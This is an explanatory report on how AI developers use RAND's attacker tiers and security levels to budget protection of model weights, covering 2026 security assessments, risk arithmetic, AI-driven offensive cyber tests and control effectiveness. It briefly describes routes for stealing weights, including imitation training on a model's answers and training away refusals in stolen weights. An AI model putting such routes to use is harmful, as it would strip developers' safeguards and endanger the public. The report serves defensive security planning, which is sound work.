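# How AI developers turn attacker tiers into security budgets and priorities

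## Model weights, attacker tiers and security levels

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to protect it from potential thieves ranging from amateurs working alone to the intelligence services of large states. No company can defend equally well against all of them. Security teams in many industries therefore sort possible attackers into tiers by skill and resources, decide which tiers to defend against, and then choose controls. Controls are measures that make theft harder, slower or easier to detect, and they can be technical, physical (such as locks and guards) or related to staff (such as background checks). Stopping a stronger tier costs more and causes more inconvenience, so an AI developer's security budget depends a good deal on which attackers it means to stop.

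The main thing to protect is the model's weights. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, and instructions for calculating with them. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly feed the model text, compare its predictions with what actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The model's abilities come from the resulting values. The weights are stored as files, so anyone who copies those files has the most important part of the model.

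### What a thief gets, and what a thief still needs

Most of the vocabulary in this field comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the nonprofit research organisation RAND. The report concentrates on weights because developers spend so much to produce them, including on computing power, training data and many small improvements in method. It cites estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the development costs that a rival would have to pay to reproduce the model from scratch.

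The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, because most of them are not in the weights. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, describes four layers of protection against misuse in plans on its safety policy web page. The company vets customers who want looser rules, uses separate programs to screen requests and answers in real time, checks conversations again afterwards, and watches for new ways to get around the screening. All four run on machines that the developer controls, so none of them applies to a stolen copy run elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. That training is in the weights, but someone who holds the weights can remove the refusals by training the model further.

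Stolen model weights carry little of the protection that a developer puts around a model. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models have identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public behind broader screening, but offered Mythos 5 by invitation only because tests had found a large jump in its ability to attack computer systems. A thief who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

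A developer also cannot undo the theft. The same commentary describes an incident in April 2026 in which contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a digital key that let them use several Anthropic models, including an unreleased one, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It could do this because the contractors were sending requests to Anthropic's machines and never held the weights, whereas a developer cannot shut off access to copied weights. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press accounts of leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in early 2024.

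A thief still needs computing power to run a stolen model. RAND put the cost of running a model of GPT-4's generation at under $5 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or roughly 750,000 words. That figure excludes the cost of getting started. Weights that fill a terabyte or more do not fit on one chip, so the thief must own or rent a cluster of specialised hardware. This would hold back a hobbyist, but would hardly hinder a state or a criminal group able to rent servers under a false name.

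The thief also needs the architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it contains far less information, many researchers and engineers need to know it, and one of them could memorize it. A thief might also work it out from the layout of the stolen files. A developer therefore cannot rely on a secret architecture to make stolen weights useless.

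Weights are easier to guard in two respects. They are very large, which makes copying them slower and easier to notice. Few employees need to read them in full, so a developer can have staff work through interfaces that return the model's answers without giving access to the file. But a commercial model has to be available to customers around the clock, so the developer cannot store the weights offline, as one might with an archive of state secrets. Much of the cost of protecting weights comes from having to keep them in use.

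### RAND's five tiers and five levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at leading AI companies, and defined five categories of attacker "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each being the protection needed to thwart attackers in the category with the same number. The table summarizes the tiers and lists a few typical controls for each level.

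| Attacker tier | Rough scale of one operation | Example attacker | Typical controls at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist trying well-known tricks on many targets | SL1: prompt software updates, basic limits on who can log in to what |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A freelance hacker looking for an easy victim | SL2: a second proof of identity at login, encrypted storage, no weights on laptops |
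| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | A well-known criminal hacking group, or a disgruntled employee | SL3: few and centrally managed copies, copy-resistant interfaces, a programme to detect disloyal staff |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million | A foreign intelligence agency on an ordinary assignment | SL4: confidential computing, output limits, more independent layers |
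| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the handful of operations that a leading state ranks highest | SL5: fully isolated networks, purpose-built hardware around the weights, heavy physical security |

The entries for the upper levels include confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated even while a chip is working on it, so that the machine's operator cannot read the weights out of its memory. An output limit is a cap on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, ideally enforced by hardware. Layers are independent when an attacker must beat each one separately, so that one stolen password or faulty program does not expose everything.

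The tiers classify operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence service might run an OC4 operation against one company and, if its government cared enough, an OC5 operation against another. RAND found that even the most advanced states run OC5 operations infrequently. It intended the tiers as thresholds along a continuum, and their definitions take precedence over their titles, which only give an intuitive picture. Each tier includes all the abilities of the tiers below it, so a state can send the same fraudulent email as an amateur, and often that will be enough.

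OC3 is the most mixed of the five tiers. It groups outside criminals with insiders, and the controls that stop one may do little against the other. RAND's experts judged the tier's ability to carry out each attack by whichever member was best at it.

Attackers' budgets grow a million-fold from the lowest tier to the highest, in steps of ten, a hundred, ten and a hundred times. A developer that can just withstand a $1 million operation still faces two very different threats, one with ten times that budget and another with a thousand times. These sums understate states' resources because they cover only spending on the single operation. RAND warned against judging a system's safety by the price of an attack, such as assuming that nobody will break in through a web browser if a suitable flaw costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has a stock of such flaws, and a staff to use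 them, pays only the small extra cost of one more use. That stock can be very large, given that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and outside estimates of North Korea's yearly spending ran from about $400 million to $800 million.

Most of RAND's analysis assumes that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. Protecting model weights is much harder than the tiers indicate for a developer whose own government is willing to use its powers against companies in its territory.

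Each security level matches a set of measures to a likely outcome. A system at SL3 will probably withstand criminal groups and insiders, and one at SL4 will probably withstand most standard state operations. For SL5, RAND claimed only that one could plausibly argue that the system would stop most top-priority operations. Completing the list of controls doesn't guarantee these outcomes at any level. The experts' feasibility scores for individual attacks agreed much more closely for the lower three attacker tiers than for OC4 and OC5.

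RAND did not say which security level a developer should reach, and not every developer needs SL5. The right level depends on what a thief could do with the particular model and how much harm would follow, and RAND described the measurement of such risks as a field in its infancy. Some models need no secrecy at all, because once a developer has published a model's weights, as several companies do by policy, guarding its own copy against theft achieves nothing. If a developer is at SL3, certain attackers would probably fail to steal its weights, but most of the disagreement about security budgets is over whether that level is good enough.

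### Where developers stood in December 2026

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies stood at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council at the White House and has studied the practices of both developers, said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and far short of the security needed against an attacker like China.

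Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The point about access is fair, because an outside reviewer cannot test whether a control works or give credit for one that the company keeps secret, so the rating could be too high or too low. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not verify the story. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating but relies on the same newspaper, so it adds no independent support. Earlier in the year, the online essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* had placed frontier AI companies (those with the most capable models) broadly at SL3.

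Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, offers better evidence in an appendix on the security of its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises the company's protections as meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states that use novel chains of zero-days are explicitly out of scope. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, and a chain uses several in succession to get from an outer system to a protected one. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently defend against these attackers. Faisal adds that the company said it was investing heavily to be able to do so.

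Anthropic calls this set of protections ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. ASL-3 and SL3 belong to separate scales and seem to treat insiders differently. RAND's third tier includes insiders, whereas Anthropic narrowed its own standard in May 2025 by amending a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state has compromised. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A developer can therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall somewhat short of SL3, which fits Rosen's remark. The unnamed sources, the outside expert and Anthropic itself all say that Anthropic's defences can't reliably stop capable state attackers. The evidence on OpenAI's position is thinner and comes chiefly from the newspaper's sources and Rosen.

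The August appendix lists ten controls already in place, including limits on outgoing data, a rule that two people must approve access to weights, physical security keys, a block on unapproved programs, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten, but blacked out the caveats in the public version and did not indicate which six controls they apply to, so an outsider cannot tell how complete the set is.

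Anthropic also gave three reasons to expect the job to get harder. First, it keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose own security varies, and every new site is another place to attack. Second, AI models, which attackers can also use, are improving faster than defences. Third, as developers check customers' identities more strictly and make it harder to imitate a model by collecting its answers, attackers who want an unrestricted model have more reason to steal the weights.

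Developers have begun to respond to state attackers in particular. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that laboratories were recruiting from American intelligence services, with OpenAI reportedly recruiting from the CIA. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do a lot more and should be required to. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen suggested cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These steps could also slow the development of new models.

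A developer that accepts some of this criticism still has to decide how much to spend on security, which depends on how likely a theft is, how much damage it would do and how far another dollar would reduce either. It also has to decide what to spend the money on, since a programme for detecting disloyal employees and a network with no outside connection stop different attackers. Finally, it has to decide what to do first. A company just short of SL3 could finish the cheaper work against criminals and insiders before it turns to states. Or it could start now on isolated buildings and special hardware that will protect nothing for years, and leave open some gaps that criminals and insiders could exploit in the meantime.

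## How an attacker tier becomes a list of controls

A developer that decides to stop criminal groups, but not yet foreign intelligence services, still has to work out which controls it needs. RAND listed the ways someone could steal model weights, asked experts which tiers of attacker could use each one, and used their answers to assign controls to security levels. This gives a checklist for each level, but to set a budget, the developer also needs to know how often attackers will try and how much each control lowers their chances of success.

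### Scoring the attack routes

RAND identified 38 distinct attack routes towards the weights and sorted them into nine categories. It normally included a route only if it found evidence of its use in a real attack. It made exceptions for some newer routes, several of them specific to AI, that most of the experts who commented thought likely. It also included a few that several experts said attackers had used without the public finding out.

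| Category | Routes | Example | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw in software that the victim has not updated | Fairly close |
| Misusing existing logins | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Fairly close |
| Undermining the login system itself | 4 | Using a weakness in its encryption | Fairly close |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights | Fairly close |
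| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers | Most agreed that feasibility was very uncertain |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable | Wide disagreement |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a building | Wide disagreement |
| Suppliers | 3 | Tampering with software that the developer uses | Wide disagreement |
| People | 5 | Bribing an employee | Wide disagreement |

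Experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each of the five tiers, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six were government security specialists and only two specialised in insider threats. RAND collected initial estimates, asked the experts to correct its tentative scores, and then brought experts together in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An unchallenged score might therefore reflect either agreement or a lack of attention. The published scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions, excluding any that known cases contradicted.

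Each score roughly represents the likelihood that a single operation from the tier could carry out the attack on an average technology company with only the widely available protections of SL1. If the attack consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the victim had that defence. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. They also considered whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

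A score of 4 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of theft. The scores also don't measure how well an attack route works against a company that already has the controls against it, so a developer at SL3 can't use them to calculate how much safer it would be at SL4.

To turn scores into a checklist, RAND assigned the controls against each route to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on that route. If experts scored a route 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 for OC1 through OC5, the controls against it would start at SL3, because OC3 is the lowest tier with a score above 1. SL4 and SL5 would include them too, because each level contains everything in the levels below it. If OC3 had scored 1, the controls would start at SL4.

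The rule treats scores of 2 and 5 alike, so an item on the SL3 list might block a criminal group's most reliable method or one that would seldom work, and a reader of the list can't tell which. RAND found that the experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which contributed most to security.

RAND also adjusted the lists by judgement, after discussing with experts how controls interact and what should happen when one fails. For example, it requires two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, numbers that don't come from any single route's score.

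Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for the three lower tiers but above 1 for OC4 or OC5. A developer that aims only at SL3 can leave out the controls specific to those eight, and RAND suspected that many companies had not considered them at all. Moving from SL3 to SL4 means adding those controls and also strengthening defences that SL3 already has, because states are better than criminals at using the other 30 routes too. At SL3, for instance, staff reach the weights only through restricted software, while SL4 calls for specialised hardware at every external connection.

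The list is probably too short for the most capable attackers. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND assumed that states also have methods unknown to these experts. It scored each route separately, so the scores leave out an attacker's skill at combining routes.

### The arithmetic of routes, layers and repeated attempts

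RAND warned that extra spending on one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. If a developer guards its main servers very well but forgets to protect a second copy of the weights, a thief can take that copy.

As a hypothetical example of how this affects a budget, suppose three separate routes each lead all the way to the weights, and an attacker's chances of success over a year are 20%, 10% and 5%. The weights stay safe only if the attacker fails on all three. The probability of that is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 68%, so the overall chance of theft is about 32%.

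Halving the largest chance, from 20% to 10%, lowers the total to about 23%. Halving the smallest lowers it only to about 30%, and even closing that route would leave 28%. In general, halving one route's chance lowers the total by half that chance multiplied by the probability that all the other routes fail. Here the reduction is 8.6 percentage points for the largest route and 1.8 for the smallest, so halving the largest is the better use of money unless it costs nearly five times as much as halving the smallest.

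The best purchase changes as the developer reduces each risk. Once the developer has halved the 20% route, two routes are at 10%, and halving either one removes only 4.3 percentage points. If the security team keeps improving the same defence, each improvement removes less risk, and the neglected routes make up a growing share of what remains.

Layers work differently, because a thief on a given route has to get through all of them. If each layer stops half of the attacks that reach it, two layers let through a quarter and four let through about 6%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. Suppose instead that a shared failure, such as the theft of an administrator's account that controls every layer, has a 5% chance of opening them all at once. The table compares the two cases for the numbers of layers that RAND requires.

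| Layers | Chance of success if layers are independent | Chance of success with a 5% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (as at SL3) | 25% | 29% |
| 4 (as at SL4) | 6% | 11% |
| 8 (as at SL5) | 0.4% | 5% |

If the layers share a weakness, adding more cannot bring the chance below 5%. A developer with four layers would gain about as much from removing the weakness as from adding four more. Counting security products is therefore a poor way to measure protection, since several may rely on the same login system or trusted employee.

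RAND's scores are for a single operation, and RAND noted that the combined chance of success is higher when many operations of the same kind are likely. If each operation has a 5% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. To keep that chance down to 5%, the developer would have to reduce the chance for each operation to about 0.25%.

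The 64% figure is close to an upper bound if each operation has a 5% chance of success. If all 20 operations depend on whether the developer's network contains one particular flaw, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the combined chance will be closer to 5%. Real attempts probably fall between these two cases. After a failed attempt, the developer may be more alert or the attacker may know better what to try next, so later operations may have a different chance of success.

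### What a tier leaves out

An attacker's tier describes what an operation can do, not whether anyone will launch it. The experts considered whether an attacker would be willing to use a given route if stealing the weights required it, but they assumed that the attacker wanted the weights. A developer has to estimate separately whether attackers want its weights, based on the value of its models and what it knows about its enemies.

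The difference can reverse the order of the threats. Suppose that a top-priority state operation would succeed half the time, but that a particular developer has only a 1% chance of facing one in a given year. The chance that a state steals the weights that year is then 0.5%. A criminal group that makes 20 independent attempts in the same year, each with a 2% chance of success, has about a 33% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer still shouldn't ignore the state, which might do far more damage with the weights. But it can't get from a tier to an expected loss without estimating the number of attempts.

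Evidence on the number of attempts is poor. RAND wrote that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and cited a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Such operations are spread across foreign governments, armies, companies and infrastructure, and the share aimed at any one AI developer is unknown. That share also depends on how well other targets are defended, because some attackers will switch targets if a developer becomes too hard to attack.

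Grouping criminals and insiders in OC3 causes another problem. RAND did so because a robust defence against either takes a similar investment, and its SL3 list contains the measures against both. But each OC3 score reflects whichever member of the tier is strongest in that area, so together the scores describe an attacker with an employee's access and a criminal syndicate's technical skill. Few real attackers have both, unless a syndicate recruits an employee.

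For budgeting, it makes more sense to estimate the threats from criminals and insiders separately. If each group has a 10% chance of stealing the weights in a year, the combined chance is 19%, and a perfect defence against criminals would still leave 10%. A developer that had spent heavily on keeping outsiders out could report completing most of the SL3 checklist even though the risk from its employees had barely fallen.

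RAND ranked all attackers on a single scale, and acknowledged that this simplifies differences in their money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access. A disgruntled engineer may have no budget or accomplices, and belongs in the third tier only because of existing access. So a developer that works up the levels in order will deal with this person late. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

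### How AI moves attackers between tiers

RAND based its scores on what was feasible in 2024 and warned that some could change substantially. The tiers rest on the assumption that skilled work requires skilled people, who are scarce and expensive. If an AI model can do part of that work, a small operation can carry out attacks that used to require a larger one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published strong evidence of this on 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The network, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute spent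 five months building it with a security firm, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

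The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether the models could avoid detection, as a thief would have to while copying a very large file of weights out of a developer's systems.

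Other conditions may have made the task harder. Thesis9 points out that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI described its results as a lower bound on the models' abilities.

A $168 attack fits within the $1,000 that RAND allows an amateur operation, but that doesn't mean amateurs can now do the work of a criminal syndicate, let alone a state. An amateur would need a model as capable as Astra with its safeguards off, and OpenAI offers its less restricted version only to approved security users. The amateur would also need to defeat any defenders who were watching. Still, the result suggests that at least one part of a serious intrusion, getting from a foothold to control of a well-designed network, no longer requires a team of experts.

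AI has quickly made this part of an intrusion easier. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier and much weaker test network, though AISI recorded success in only three of its ten attempts. AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time human experts need for the task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that newer models then beat the faster trend.

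How soon such abilities reach criminals depends largely on open-weight models, whose published weights let anyone run them without supervision. In 2025 these models trailed the best closed ones on security tasks by six to ten months. AISI found in 2026 that the gap had narrowed, but cautioned that open models might not repeat the latest jumps. Open models can also be very cheap to run. The Decoder reports that one long test run on AISI's earlier networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are per attempt and don't reflect how often each model succeeds, but an attacker who pays about a dollar per attempt can afford many failures.

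So far, attacks outside the laboratory suggest that AI is increasing the number of attempts more than it is giving amateurs the powers of a state. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that the NCSC had seen this rise since September. The agency said that AI was making attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, but that the weaknesses they exploited were not new and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise expects AI to increase the speed and scale of hostile operations without fundamentally changing attackers' goals. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, going from 20 independent attempts to 100 raises the chance that at least one succeeds from 18% to 63%.

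Defenders have the same technology. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that AI was helping software makers find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects a company only after the company installs it. Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the agency, argued in September that attackers would gain more because defenders cannot yet use AI as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Martin notes that no matching rise in attacks had appeared by then. The November reports of a rise lend Chismon's view some support, but two months of observations cannot settle the matter.

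There is also evidence that AI models still can't carry out the hardest attacks. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, tests models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the top category, Elite. Hacking ability also probably helps much less with the seven physical routes and five routes through people that make up almost a third of RAND's list, because someone still has to enter the building or win over the employee.

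A developer can therefore expect AI to change some scores a lot and others very little. Suppose AI raised OC3's score from 1 to 2 on one of the eight routes that RAND had considered feasible only for states. Under RAND's rule, the controls against that route would move from SL4 to SL3. A developer with every control on the 2024 SL3 checklist could then no longer be confident of stopping the criminals and insiders that SL3 is meant to stop. To keep the same level of protection, it would have to reassess the routes regularly and pay for some SL4 controls early, even if it had never intended to defend against states.

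## Which controls stop criminals, opportunists and insiders

RAND's lists for SL1 to SL3 contain dozens of controls, too many for a developer to put in place at once. To decide which to buy first, a developer has to compare each control's effect with its cost. Researchers and insurers have measured the effects of a few common controls, such as multi-factor authentication. For most controls specific to protecting model weights, developers have to rely on expert judgement alone.

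### Cost-effectiveness against each tier

A control's cost-effectiveness is the amount by which it reduces expected loss, divided by its full cost. Expected loss is the probability of a theft multiplied by the damage it would do. Full cost includes equipment and licences, the wages of the people who run the control, and the working time everyone else loses to it. Staff can be a large part of that cost. At SL3, RAND asked for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, so a developer with 4,000 employees would need 200 security staff.

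The developer should work out this ratio separately for each attacker tier, and within OC3 separately for outside criminals and insiders. In a hypothetical example, a theft would do $1 billion of damage, whoever commits it. Hardware login keys cost $2 million a year and lower the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 6% for outside criminals and from 5% to 4.9% for insiders. The expected loss falls by $40 million for criminals and $1 million for insiders, so each dollar spent prevents $20 of expected loss from criminals and 50 cents from insiders. A programme to detect disloyal staff costs $4 million and lowers the insiders' chance from 5% to 3%, so each dollar prevents $5 of expected loss from insiders and none from criminals.

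If the developer looked only at totals, it would clearly choose the keys, even though insiders account for nearly half of the risk that remains once the keys are in place.

A real developer would have to guess several of these inputs, especially the yearly chance of theft. It can better estimate how much a control lowers that chance, at least for controls that many other companies also use.

### Login and patching, where measurements exist

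Multifactor login requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code sent by text message, a prompt in a phone app or a small hardware key. It mainly stops outsiders who have stolen or guessed a password, so it is most useful against OC1, OC2 and the outside criminals in OC3. It does little against an employee who logs in with their own key.

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts that used Microsoft's login service between April and September 2022. Victims often don't report break-ins, so Microsoft specialists examined a sample of suspicious accounts by hand, and the researchers scaled up the results to all accounts. They estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a 99.22% lower rate.

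Some of that difference might arise because companies that require multifactor login are also more careful in other ways. A second test partly deals with this problem. It covered 7,861 accounts with multifactor login whose passwords had leaked and been tried by attackers. Multifactor login stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Text messages failed 1.66% of the time and Microsoft's phone app just under 1%.

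Attackers who target a particular victim succeed more often. In a 2019 study of Google's consumer accounts by Doerfler and colleagues, cited by Meyer and colleagues, extra login checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of mass phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. AI developers should expect to be targeted, so the 76% figure is probably the most relevant to them.

One of the main weaknesses of codes is that a thief can set up a fake login page, capture the code an employee types in, and use it at once on the real page. A hardware key produces a cryptographic response that works only for the genuine site's address, so a fake page collects nothing useful. Microsoft's breakdown covers text messages and apps but not hardware keys, so it doesn't show how much those add. RAND accepted texts and apps at SL1, but from SL2 it required hardware keys for anything that touches the weights,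 with a fresh check after about 60 seconds.

Multifactor login appears much less effective in data on whole companies. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of real organisations, includes a 2023 analysis by the insurance broker Marsh. Marsh asked companies which of eleven controls they used and compared their answers with their insurance claims for cyber incidents. The table shows six of the results and the approximate reduction in the chance of a claim that each implies.

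| Control | Times less likely to make a claim | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (removing or locking down features that attackers could use) | 5.58 | 82% |
| Managing accounts with special privileges | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring laptops and servers | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multifactor login | 1.44 | 31% |

Multifactor login came last of the eleven controls. The review suggests that companies may apply it inconsistently. The effect can be roughly estimated for a company with 1,000 accounts, using Microsoft's rates and assuming that break-ins are independent. If every account has multifactor login, attackers have about an 8% chance of compromising at least one over five months. If the company exempts 50 accounts, perhaps because they belong to contractors or rely on old software, the chance rises to about 44%, and almost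 all of the risk comes from those 50.

Marsh's ranking also has weaknesses. Marsh tested each control separately, so hardening looks more effective than it is if companies that harden their systems also do many other things well. Another study in the review found that companies with multifactor login were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack (69% against 81%). Multifactor login doesn't help restore lost files, so the likely explanation is that better-run companies tend to have both multifactor login and a way to recover. Insurance claims also cover only losses that victims notice. They are a reasonable guide to ordinary crime, but secretly copying a model's weights might never lead to a claim.

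Even so, reducing the attack surface (everything an attacker could reach and try to exploit) and patching (installing software fixes promptly) came out on top in study after study. The insurer Coalition found that customers with one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim, and that those using software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely. Patching works against any outsider who relies on known flaws. It can't stop zero-day attacks, which use flaws that don't have a fix yet, or insiders who misuse a valid login.

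RAND gives production systems, which serve customers, 21 days to install security updates at SL2 and seven days to install critical ones at SL3. For employees' devices, the deadlines are seven days and two days. Whether the shorter deadlines are worth the disruption depends on how quickly attackers can turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time from discovery to a confirmed attack method fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. Even the 21-day deadline would usually have been soon enough at the 2022 speed, but at ten hours, a production system patched on the last permitted day is exposed for more than 20 days at SL2 and six and a half days at SL3.

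No team can fix every flaw within hours. Attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known flaws, and the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a list of those already being exploited, which a developer can fix first. It can also remove internet-facing services it doesn't need, so that they never need an urgent fix. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that "the attack surface is the vulnerability" against a persistent attacker.

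A company can reduce its attack surface only so far without cutting back its business. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. AI developers that keep adding data centres and suppliers should therefore expect more security incidents, even if they maintain their security standards.

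The basic controls also leave a good deal of risk. The review describes a survey of companies by Gandal and colleagues (2023) that covered six easy measures: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, device monitoring, no unsupported software, and encryption. Of the companies with all six, 42% reported an attack in the previous year, compared with 80% of the others.

### Controls around the weights

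Researchers have mostly studied controls they can observe by scanning a company's network from outside. These scans can't detect how a company stores its most valuable files or who can open them, so the lack of data on the next four controls is little evidence either way about how well they work. The case for them depends on the judgment of RAND's experts and on how the controls operate.

**Few, central copies.** This control addresses forgotten copies of the weights. At SL2, RAND still allowed researchers to make copies that nobody tracked centrally, provided that the developer either blocked or regularly searched for copies that broke its rules. At SL3, the weights sit in a small number of centrally managed places, on machines that do nothing else, and staff can't freely make another copy. This helps against OC2 and both halves of OC3. Most of the other controls also depend on it, because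 a developer can't monitor or restrict access to a copy it has lost track of. Most of the cost comes at the start, when engineers have to move existing work onto the central copies.

**Giving fewer people access** lowers the risk that an insider steals the weights or an outsider takes over an insider's account. Suppose each person carries a 0.1% chance per year of one or the other, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one case in a year is then about 63% with 1,000 people, under 10% with 100, and about 2% with 20. In practice the gain would be smaller, because attackers would concentrate on the people who still had access, and those people usually have the most powerful permissions.

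For SL3, RAND suggested that at most 100 people be allowed to run their own code on the weights with restricted output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. None of them should have permanent access, so permissions expire unless someone renews them. The closest thing to a measurement is Marsh's ranking, which put managing privileged accounts second. Giving fewer people access costs little money but can slow research.

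The narrowest interface to the weights accepts text and returns only the model's answer. Researchers who need to train the model further get a few additional functions that the security team has checked. These functions are hard to check because one that seems harmless can still expose the model. For example, someone can copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight.

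Some researchers need to run code that nobody has checked. RAND suggested letting them run it on a protected server that limits how much data each researcher can take out, for example to one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a one-terabyte model. But an attacker who controlled 50 such accounts would need only 20 months, or five months if a compressed copy a quarter of the size were good enough. The limit on each person therefore gives much less protection unless there is also a limit on the number of people or on their combined output.

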